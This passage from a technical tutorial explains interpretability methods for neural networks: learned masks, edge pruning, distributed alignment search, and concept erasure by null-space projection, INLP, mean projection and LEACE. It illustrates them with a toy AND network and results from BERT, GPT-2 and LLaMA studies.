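Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%. Both networks could still compute c + d after losing every weight in the mask for a + b, so they had learned addition twice. The inverted masks are stronger evidence than the sparse masks alone, which show that a small set of weights is enough for a sum, though the network might normally use others too. The feedforward network still scored 20% on a + b after losing those weights, which suggests that its mask missed some useful ones, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

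When a network used the same inputs and outputs to add and multiply numbers, the masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are.

### Masks over activations to remove

De Cao and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They trained masks and replacement values on 11,000 synthetic sentences and tested them on 1,000 others, changing the hidden units only when the model read the subject. Overwriting five units made the model prefer the wrong verb form in 88.8% of cases. For pronouns after the name of a profession, overwriting an average of 5.7 units reversed the choice between "he" and "she" in 95.8% of cases. Leaving out the KL term hardly changed the accuracy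 on verbs or the number of units, which the researchers take as a sign that these units do little else.

When the researchers overwrote the chosen units at every word, about three units were enough to change the verb in 99.3% of cases. Those masks often included units 776 and 988, which an earlier study had found by zeroing units one at a time. The masks for the subject alone never included either, so the units a mask selects depend on where the intervention takes place. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units they found at the subject start a memory of its number, which other units then hold.

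Training the mask also set the values put into the chosen units. An LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and 11 of the 12 values learned for verbs at the subject were above 0.8 or below −0.8. Pushing units close to their limits may have a stronger effect than their usual values, so the 88.8% doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on them.

Another kind of mask removes as many activations as possible while keeping the output the same. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained such masks for a sentiment classifier based on BERT, an early transformer. Overwriting 67.6% of its hidden states (the vectors at each position and layer) with a learned baseline changed its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 37.9% to 38.9%.

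They warn that such results suffer from "hindsight bias". For example, if a network has to determine whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because the answer for that shortened sequence is still "yes". But the network has to count the other digits to determine that they are unnecessary. The same problem arises in the AND network, where a removal mask with learned constants would discard h1, as optimal ablation did, although the intact network relies on h1 to reach its threshold on [1,1].

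To reduce this bias, the researchers trained a small classifier on many inputs to predict the mask from the network's hidden states. The classifier can discard only what those states already show to be unnecessary. In the counting task, it kept all the 8s and 1s once the hidden states contained the question. Unlike the exhaustive search, its results matched the known importance of the states almost exactly.

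### Masks over activations to swap

Learned constants can reverse an output, but they reveal little about what the chosen components carry. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) instead learned which components' activations to swap in from another input. They gave the language model LLaMA-13B prompts that assign numbers to x and y and ask for their sum or difference. They wanted to find the components that copy the value of x to the last token before the model does the arithmetic.

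The researchers specified two effects that swapping the right components should have:

- if the source has a different value of x, the answer should change to the source's answer;
- if the source has a different operation, the answer should stay the same.

The mask covers the outputs of all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs at the last token. For each component with base value v and source value v′, the network runs on wv + (1 − w)v′, so w = 1 means no swap. The loss is

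loss = L_value + L_operation + λR(w)

where the first two terms measure how far the outputs are from the two desired effects, and R penalises swapping many components. R grows with the square root of the swapped share, so two half-swaps cost more than one full swap. This pushes the entries towards 0 or 1 without random sampling. Davies and colleagues clamp w to that range during training and round it afterwards, which typically made little difference.

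With 90 training examples, the search selected nine attention heads and one MLP. The table gives the share of held-out examples with the desired effect, counting only the first digit of the answer.

| Components swapped | New x changes the answer | New operation leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten, trained on the first effect only | 93% | 11% |
| Ten, trained on both effects | 84% | 82% |

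Training on the first effect alone selected ten MLPs in later layers, only one of which was also in the other mask. Those MLPs probably represent the final answer, since swapping them also changes the answer when only the operation differs. A mask for "the value of x" is therefore only as specific as its training loss, and another condition might have narrowed the selection further.

### Masks over connections

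Two components can each matter to a task without exchanging any information that matters to it. Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the mask on the connections between components. Let y_j be the output of component j on the current input and ỹ_j its output on a similar input with a different answer. Component i then receives

Σ [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

where the sum runs over all earlier components, and z_ji is 1 if the connection from j to i stays in the circuit. Each component can therefore receive a different mixture. The residual stream normally stores only a running total, so the method has to keep every component's output separately, which takes a lot of memory.

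The loss has a term for faithfulness to the full model and two terms for sparsity:

loss = KL + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the share of connections removed, and t is a target that rises during training. High sparsity was hard to reach with the first set of masks alone, so a second set can remove all of a component's outgoing connections at once.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, with 30 sentence templates and 96.6% of the connections removed. After training on 200 examples, edge pruning gave a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model in 46 minutes. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, gave 0.92 in just over five hours. EAP, which estimates every connection's effect from gradients, gave 3.47 in 21 seconds. With zero ablation, edge pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs.

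They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, on true-or-false expressions such as "(not False) and False". With an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 connections scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 connections scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Despite the similar accuracies, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model only 90% and 91.25% of the time, respectively. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which suggests that the model solves the task in partly the same way with both prompts.

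*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applied a modified version to a GPT-2-style model. The model predicts numerical values, so squared error replaced the KL term. The circuits for predicting two consecutive tokens shared no connections, which the paper interprets as evidence that the two predictions use mostly different mechanisms.

This interpretation needs a comparison with repeated searches for the same token, because several circuits can perform one task equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an exhaustive study of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which found several zero-error circuits in a single network. Larger networks had substantially more valid explanations. If two searches on the same task can return quite different circuits, finding different circuits for two tasks is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

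### When the concept doesn't lie along the units

Selecting activations with a mask assumes that each unit either belongs to the concept or doesn't. In the AND network, no mask over h1 and h2 can isolate p. Suppose we want to change p to its value in the source and leave q alone. There are only four possible masks, and we can test each on all sixteen pairs of base and source:

| Units swapped | Pairs with the right output |
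|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| h1 | 15 |
| h2 | 11 |
| Both | 12 |

With a binary mask, gradient descent can get at most 15 of the 16 outputs right. The one failure is again the base [0,1] with the source [1,1]. Swapping both units fixes this pair but also brings in the source's value of q, which makes the output wrong for four other pairs. The table also shows that 12 outputs are right without any swap, so the best mask raises the total by only three.

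The units are only one set of axes for describing the hidden layer. We can rotate the axes by defining two new coordinates:

y1 = 0.940h1 + 0.342h2

y2 = −0.342h1 + 0.940h2

This is a rotation by −20 degrees, which undoes the rotation in the network's first layer, so y1 equals p and y2 equals q. On the failed pair, the base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Swapping y1 gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.598 and h2 = 1.282, which are the values the network computes on [1,1]. O is then 0.08, so the answer is "true". All sixteen pairs give the right output with this rotation. A mask can therefore fail to isolate a concept that the network represents in another direction.

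### Learning the rotation

In the AND network, we can read the right rotation off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced with this example, learns it. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a variable such as p and chooses a place in the network and a number of dimensions k. The method rotates the base and source representations with the same matrix R, replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back. For a single direction u of length 1, this amounts to

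h′ = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)]u

The loss compares the network's output after the swap with the output of the algorithm after the same swap of its variable:

loss = Σ cross-entropy(network after swap, algorithm after swap)

The sum is over pairs of base and source. Cross-entropy is high when the network gives the algorithm's output a low probability. Gradient descent changes only R, not the network's weights.

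The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. In the AND network, swapping h1 scores 94% and swapping y1 scores 100%. But a perfect score doesn't determine the exact direction. Any rotation between about −14 and −23 degrees also gets all sixteen pairs right, because the answer changes only when O crosses zero.

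Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true" and (A, B, C, C) is "false". The obvious algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, which gives it two variables to compare. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for these variables with up to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached 60%. Of the ways to assign the variables to units, the one closest to the learned rotation reached 73%.

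DAS can also produce evidence against a hypothesis. Accuracy never exceeded 55% when the hypothesis was that the network stores which object comes first. It was also about 50% when the researchers looked for the first object inside the directions for the left pair's equality. The network therefore seems to represent the equality itself, separately from the objects being compared.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional representations, the full rotation R contains 16.8 million numbers. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) saves computation by learning only the k directions that the swap uses.

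### Learning how many directions to swap

DAS doesn't determine k. In the AND network, k = 1 is right, and k = 2 would replace the whole hidden layer and lower the score to 12 out of 16. For a representation with 1,024 dimensions, finding the right k would in principle take 1,024 searches, one for each possible value.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, solve this with boundless DAS, which combines the rotation with a learned mask. Instead of learning a separate entry for every coordinate, it learns the boundaries of a block of neighbouring coordinates for each variable. If the block runs from b₁ to b₂, coordinate k has the mask value

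M_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β)

The mask is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. The edges are soft at first, so gradient descent can move them. The researchers then lower β towards zero to sharpen the edges, and round the mask for the final test. Because the rotation can put any directions next to each other, one block is enough for each variable.

They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which had to say whether an amount such as $3.50 lies between two given prices. One hypothesis was that Alpaca checks whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Another was that it compares the amount's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range. Swaps based on the boundary checks were at least 85% accurate, and Alpaca itself answers correctly 85% of the time. Swaps based on the midpoint hypothesis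 were only about 72% accurate, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

The learned blocks can be quite wide. When *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applied boundless DAS to IOI, the block covered 14.88% of the dimensions for the position of the name and 46.87% for the correct name. Boundless DAS aligned better than ordinary DAS for the correct name, but replacing almost half of a representation hardly narrows down where the information is.

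### Finding a mechanism or making one

All these methods train an intervention to produce a chosen effect, so its success may be due more to the training than to the network. For example, the sparsest weight mask that keeps all four of the AND network's answers right removes the two input weights of size 0.342, leaving h1 = 0.940p and h2 = 0.940q. Swapping h1 in the pruned network then works on all sixteen pairs. Someone who studied only the pruned network would conclude that the network stores p in h1, which is false of the original. The mask created this simpler mechanism by deleting the weights that mixed the inputs.

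Testing on held-out inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pruned network is right on every input. Such tests are still necessary to show that a mask hasn't just fitted its training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier circuit searches used the same examples for training and evaluation. The accuracies Geiger and colleagues report for DAS also come from its training data. Davies and colleagues ran a more demanding test on multiplication, which their training never included. Swapping the same ten components changed the answer as intended in 84% of cases, and the answer stayed the same after a change of operation in 91%.

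Training the same intervention on a random network shows more directly what the training can do by itself. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the accuracy of the swaps. When the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input, accuracy rose because the search had many more random directions to choose from. They conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. But language models also have wide layers, so a high score on one needs a control of similar size.

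As a control, Wu and colleagues trained boundless DAS at the token just before the amount, where Alpaca's representations can't yet encode whether the amount is within the limits. The optimiser has the same freedom there, but there should be nothing to find. Their random rotation baseline is a weaker control because the rotation isn't trained.

Repeating the search from different random starting points shows how stable the selection is. In 25 runs with the intervention at every word, De Cao and colleagues' method always selected units 79, 498 and 776, and selected three others in 32% to 56% of runs. The first three are the safer finding, and the others may be partly interchangeable. The researchers also trained five new language models and found small sets in all of them, with an average of 4.7 units and an accuracy of 88.7%. Wu and colleagues report only the best of three runs. This is reasonable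 for finding the best alignment, because gradient descent can get stuck, but it hides how much the runs differ. Even perfect stability wouldn't rule out construction, since the sparsest weight mask in the AND network is the same every time.

Researchers can also vary the sparsity penalty to find how few components are enough, since a mask with many components has more ways to produce the effect. When Davies and colleagues did this, masks with far fewer than ten components failed to transfer the value of x, and about ten was the smallest number that scored well on both effects. This supports their choice of ten, but a different set of ten might do equally well.

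A trained intervention can also succeed when the hypothesis is about the wrong variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found directions that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an accuracy of 100%. They then searched inside those directions for the identities of the two words and found them with an accuracy of up to 98%. The directions therefore stored the two words, which later layers could compare, rather than whether one entails the other.

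## What does projecting onto a probe's null space remove?

Distributed alignment search finds its directions by training on the network's output. Directions are easier to get from a linear probe, because training one takes only representations and labels. If a probe predicts grammatical number from some direction, a researcher can delete that direction by projecting the representations onto the probe's null space, then check whether the network chooses verbs less accurately. This method assumes that the probe's direction contains only the property being tested and that no other direction contains it.

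### Deleting one direction

Dividing a linear probe's weights w by their length gives a unit vector u, and the probe's score, w·h + b, depends on h only through the number u·h. The projection subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Because u has length 1, u·h′ = u·h − (u·h)(u·u) = 0. The probe's score is then b for every input, so its answer is always the same. The probe's null space is the set of vectors v for which u·v = 0, and it has one dimension fewer than the representation. h′ is the vector in the null space closest to h.

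In the AND network, a probe for p has u = (0.940, 0.342), and u·h equals p on all four inputs. On [1,1], the projection gives

h′ = (0.598, 1.282) − 1 × (0.940, 0.342) = (−0.342, 0.940)

This is exactly the representation of [0,1], so O falls from 0.08 to −1.20 and the answer becomes "false". Likewise, [1,0] turns into [0,0], while the two inputs with p = 0 do not change. The projection therefore has the same effect as an interchange intervention with a source in which p is 0. Without information about p, the network behaves as if p were 0 rather than as if p could be either value.

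### Projecting to zero or to the mean

That result depends on u·h being 0 when p is 0, which is a coincidence of this network. The shifted network we used for zeroing has 3 added to both hidden units, so u·h is 3.85 when p is 0 and 4.85 when p is 1. The projection subtracts the full value in both cases.

| Intervention on [1,1] | O, original network | O, shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
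| Project to zero | −1.20 | −6.13 |
| Project to the mean | −0.56 | −0.56 |

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the same problem in language models, where a direction that hardly varies may still serve as a constant that the computation relies on. They therefore set the direction to its average over a dataset:

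h′ = h + [u·(h̄ − h)]u

Here h̄ is the mean representation. When the AND network's inputs are equally common, this sets p to 0.5 and leaves q unchanged, regardless of the offset.

No constant can replace the direction that carries p without causing an error in the AND network, though. With p fixed, the network gives [1,1] and [0,1] the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Optimal ablation could, however, replace h1 without causing an error.

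Belrose and colleagues also used projection to the mean without a probe for any particular property. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the predictions of the tuned lens, which decodes a prediction from an intermediate layer, and then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Directions that strongly affect a lens that predicts the model's output well thus tend to affect the model's output too. Directions found by a probe for gender or syntax may not, because the probe isn't trained to match the model's predictions.

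### Iterative nullspace projection

After one projection, a researcher can often train a new probe that finds the property along another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project all the representations onto its null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
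4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common class.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects the representations onto its null space. Each new classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections have left, so its direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. The final representations lie in the null space of every classifier. For a property with two classes, each round removes one dimension. A classifier for k classes has k weight vectors, so a round can remove up to k dimensions.

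Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP mainly for fairness. In one experiment, they used GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

To make a trained classifier ignore gender, Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP to the vectors that enter its last layer, then retrain only that layer. This can prevent a classifier from detecting gender across the whole dataset but still leave gender detectable within a group, such as nurses. They reduce this problem by training each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

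### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) adapted INLP to test what information a model uses. They studied six linguistic properties in BERT: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its dependency label), its part of speech in a fine and a coarse scheme, the type of name it belongs to, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They removed each property from BERT's last-layer vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

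Accuracy could also fall because INLP removes so many directions, so they compared each result with removing the same number of random directions. INLP could also remove other information that goes along with the property. To check this, they attached a label with the property's true value to each projected vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. These are the results in percent when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which it then got right about 94% of the time:

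| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
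| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result is clearest for the coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by less than five, and restoring the labels recovered the lost accuracy. The result for dependency labels is much less clear. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and a model that loses 738 of them will do badly whatever those dimensions contain. Even after the labels were restored, accuracy was still 20 points below the original, so INLP must have removed a lot besides the labels.

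When Elazar and colleagues attached labels to unmodified vectors and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose three to four points above the original. A return to 94% after restoring a label is therefore slightly less than a full recovery.

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much its removal hurt BERT (p = 0.871). With only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation, and raw probe accuracies are hard to compare when the most common class makes up 11% of one dataset and 86% of another. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that removing a property can be harmless even when probes find it easily. Probes found them with an accuracy far above guessing, yet removing them didn't hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need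 them in the last one.

They repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, as in its training. BERT then predicted 57.0% of words correctly. Removing the coarse parts of speech lowered this to 33.3%, and random removal lowered it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Of 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT filled 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it. These errors are more informative than the overall drop, because one would expect them from a model that has lost part-of-speech information.

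Removing a property from an earlier layer doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have recomputed the part of speech from other tokens, or from traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn.

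### When two properties go together

So far the inputs p and q of the AND network have been independent. Suppose instead that they agree 80% of the time, with [1,1] and [0,0] each occurring 40% of the time and [1,0] and [0,1] each occurring 10%.

The first probe still predicts p perfectly, and projecting out its direction leaves only q. But a second probe can predict p from q with 80% accuracy, well above the 50% from always choosing the most common class. INLP therefore continues and removes the direction of q, which leaves a vector of zeros for every input, so O is always −1.80.

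Half the damage to the representation was the loss of q, which INLP removed because q predicts p in this dataset. A researcher who followed the procedure would instead report that removing p destroyed all the information the network had. The random control would not reveal this mistake, because removing any two random directions would also remove both dimensions.

The first probe may itself point in the wrong direction, because training often includes a penalty on large weights. If we minimise the squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of the weights, the best probe for p puts a weight of 0.65 on p and 0.15 on q, since spreading the weight over two correlated inputs reduces the penalty. Projecting out this probe's direction removes some of q and leaves some of p.

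*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this is a general problem. Even in a setup chosen to make it as easy as possible to learn only the concept's features, trained probes gave some weight to other features. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, since using a correlated feature can make a probe more accurate. Null-space projection removes whatever the probe uses, so it will delete the correlated feature too.

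### Removing the difference between the averages

Mean projection doesn't require training a probe. It averages the representations in each class and removes the direction that runs from one average to the other. In the AND network's rotated coordinates (p, q), q is 1 in 80% of cases when p is 1, so the average for that class is (1, 0.8). When p is 0, the average is (0, 0.2). The difference is d = (1, 0.6), which has a q component because q varies with p.

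Mean projection, centred on the overall mean μ = (0.5, 0.5), is then

x′ = x − [(x − μ)·d / (d·d)] d

For the input (1, 1), the number in square brackets is 0.8/1.36 = 0.59. Subtracting 0.59 × (1, 0.6) gives (0.41, 0.65). Doing this to all four inputs gives both classes the same average, (0.5, 0.5). The projection has removed one dimension, and INLP does not need a second round.

In an experiment on gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The mean projection also changed the rest of the space less, so randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of biased associations between words. According to the paper, INLP probably doesn't achieve this by removing subtler forms of bias, because most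 of the effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. If removing one direction is enough, the fact that INLP removes many is poor evidence that a model spreads gender over many dimensions.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the same difference with a smaller change to the representations. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula is read from right to left. LEACE first subtracts the mean from x, then multiplies the result by W. This whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that the variance is the same in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. P then picks out the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Finally, LEACE subtracts the result from the original x.

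In the example, p and q each have a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.15. Working through the formula with these numbers gives

r(x) = x − (p − 0.5) × (1, 0.6)

For (1, 1), LEACE subtracts (0.5, 0.3) and arrives at (0.50, 0.70). It shifts each coordinate by exactly the amount one would predict from p. The table compares the methods, all centred on the mean:

| Method | [1,1] | [1,0] | [0,1] | [0,0] | Average squared change |
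|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe for p | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.25 |
| INLP | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| Mean projection | (0.41, 0.65) | (0.85, −0.09) | (0.15, 1.09) | (0.59, 0.35) | 0.38 |
| LEACE | (0.50, 0.70) | (0.50, −0.30) | (0.50, 1.30) | (0.50, 0.30) | 0.34 |

LEACE moves points less on average than mean projection does because the two methods have different target lines. Both move points parallel to d, but mean projection moves them onto the line at right angles to d, while LEACE moves them onto the line where p is 0.5, which is closer on average. Mean projection is orthogonal, so it moves each point to the nearest point on its own target line, but a point on LEACE's line can be nearer.

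### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- all classes have the same average representation;
- no coordinate of the representation has any covariance with the labels;
- no linear predictor of the label can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex. The third condition follows from the first because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as well when every input is replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, every input becomes the same vector, so the predictor can do no better than a constant. Among linear maps with a constant term that satisfy these conditions, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

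The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. After LEACE, the first coordinate of every input in the example is 0.5, so only the second can distinguish them. If we guess that p is 1 whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5, we are right on [1,1] and [0,0] and wrong on the other two. We are then right 80% of the time, as often as if we had guessed p from q before the erasure. A probe trained with cross-entropy wouldn't find this rule, because the rare errors lie far from the threshold and add as much to the loss as the frequent correct guesses take away.

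*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. AUROC can stay above 0.5 even when the class averages are equal. In the example, the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.64 for p.

LEACE also adds a negative multiple of p to the coordinate that held only q, which matters when the aim is to learn whether a network uses p. After erasure, this second coordinate is q − 0.6(p − 0.5), and the added term cancels the coordinate's correlation with p. As a result, the AND network's output O still depends on p, but in the opposite direction. With q = 1, O is now −0.74 when p is 1 and −0.38 when p is 0. Projecting out a perfect probe for p avoids this, since O then depends only on q, but it leaves p predictable from q.

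So "removing p" can mean two things when p and q are correlated. If the goal is a hiring classifier that ignores gender, there is good reason to remove whatever predicts gender, including correlated features. But testing whether a network uses p rather than q requires leaving q as it was, even though q predicts p. LEACE is better suited to fairness than to this kind of test. A later variant, SPLINCE, gives the same guarantee while preserving the representation's covariance with the main task's label, so it protects that task better.

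### Amnesic probing with fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiments on BERT for three properties with all three methods; they could not get the data for the other three properties. For a property with several classes, their version of mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of that class to the average of all the others. Each table cell gives BERT's word accuracy in percent after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. The words were visible, and the unmodified model scored 94.1%.

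| Method | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

All three methods brought the accuracy of new probes close to that of guessing the most common class. But INLP had to remove 779, 765 and 240 directions, while the other methods had to remove only 41, 45 and 12. Removing that few directions at random did almost no harm, so one can attribute the drop to the property with much more confidence.

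The new results also change how important the properties seem. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's performance by about 85 points with INLP, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop with INLP must have come from other information that it removed.

For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, INLP did less harm than its random control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rightly conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link in these cases. But the control also almost certainly removed everything, because it used 779 random directions and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. INLP can't have removed everything, because BERT did better with it than with the control. INLP's directions probably overlap. In the experiment with hidden words, 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425. Matching a random control to INLP by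 the number of directions is therefore unreliable.

Restoring the labels gives further evidence that the smaller projections are more precise. With dependency labels attached and the output layer retrained, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, but only 87.1% after INLP. Mean projection and LEACE also changed the vectors' directions less. The average cosine similarity between the original and projected vectors (1 means the same direction) was at least 0.80 for mean projection and at least 0.89 for LEACE, but 0.31 for INLP with dependency labels.

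The experiments cover one model and three related properties, and the reported figures come from a single run. One of the original findings also failed to replicate. Elazar and colleagues found that removing fine parts of speech with INLP did far more damage than random removal, but in the new run INLP needed 180 more directions, which made the control uninformative. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is faster, and adding LEACE if the controls look suspicious. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme vectors can shift a class average.

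### Readers that are not linear

INLP, mean projection and LEACE are all designed to hide a property from linear classifiers. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on the same word vectors. It recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The AND network shows how this can happen. After LEACE, the second coordinate is −0.30 or 0.70 when p is 1, and 0.30 or 1.30 when p is 0. The two classes alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them, but a classifier with three thresholds recovers p perfectly. Later layers of a language model are non-linear and could do something similar. If a model's output stays the same after a linear erasure, the model may therefore still be using the property.

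*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and follows its gradient. Let f(h) be the logit of the probe's prediction, which is zero when the probe is undecided. Each step moves the representation towards that point:

h′ = h − f(h)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

The gradient ∇f is the direction in which the logit rises fastest at h. For a linear probe, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula becomes the ordinary projection. For a non-linear probe, it differs between inputs, so the method can follow a curved boundary, and it doesn't remove a whole dimension at each step as INLP does. The method works against the probes it trains, but it doesn't guarantee that other kinds of probe would fail. Other methods try to make the representation statistically independent of the property, which would prevent any probe from recovering the property. In the AND example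 with correlated inputs, making the representation independent of p would require changing q as well.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

INLP can also remove too little. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which features determine the answer. The model reads a sentence and a copy with one noun phrase replaced, then says whether the first implies the second. "She saw a dog" implies "She saw an animal", but "She didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "She didn't see an animal". The answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference, a property called monotonicity.

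They studied versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. One version of RoBERTa was right 79.8% of the time, and probes could read both features from its final representation. Its accuracy changed by 0.06 points after INLP removed the relation between the phrases, by −0.09 after INLP removed monotonicity, and by 0.32 after INLP removed both together. By the usual reasoning, such small changes mean that the model uses neither feature.

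Rozanova and colleagues then removed the correct answer, treating it as another property. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The model has to use its representation of the answer to produce it, so the removal must have failed. They suggest that INLP removes too few dimensions when a property has only two or three classes, and that large representations contain redundant copies of the same information.

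After the removal, a newly trained linear probe could read the correct answer only about 41% of the time, but the model's own classifier still got it right 78% of the time. Rozanova and colleagues describe that classifier as linear. If it is, its weights are a linear probe that works on the projected representations, and training the new probes failed to find it. Otherwise, the answer remained in a form that only a non-linear classifier can use. In either case, a probe's accuracy falling to chance doesn't prove that the information is gone.

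Mnestic probing, an alternative to amnesic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes found. If P is INLP's projection matrix and h is the representation, amnesic probing passes Ph to the rest of the network, and mnestic probing passes h − Ph. Mnestic probing therefore tests whether those directions are sufficient. In the AND network, keeping only the direction of p turns [1,1] into [1,0] and gives O = −0.52, so p alone is not enough for the answer "true".

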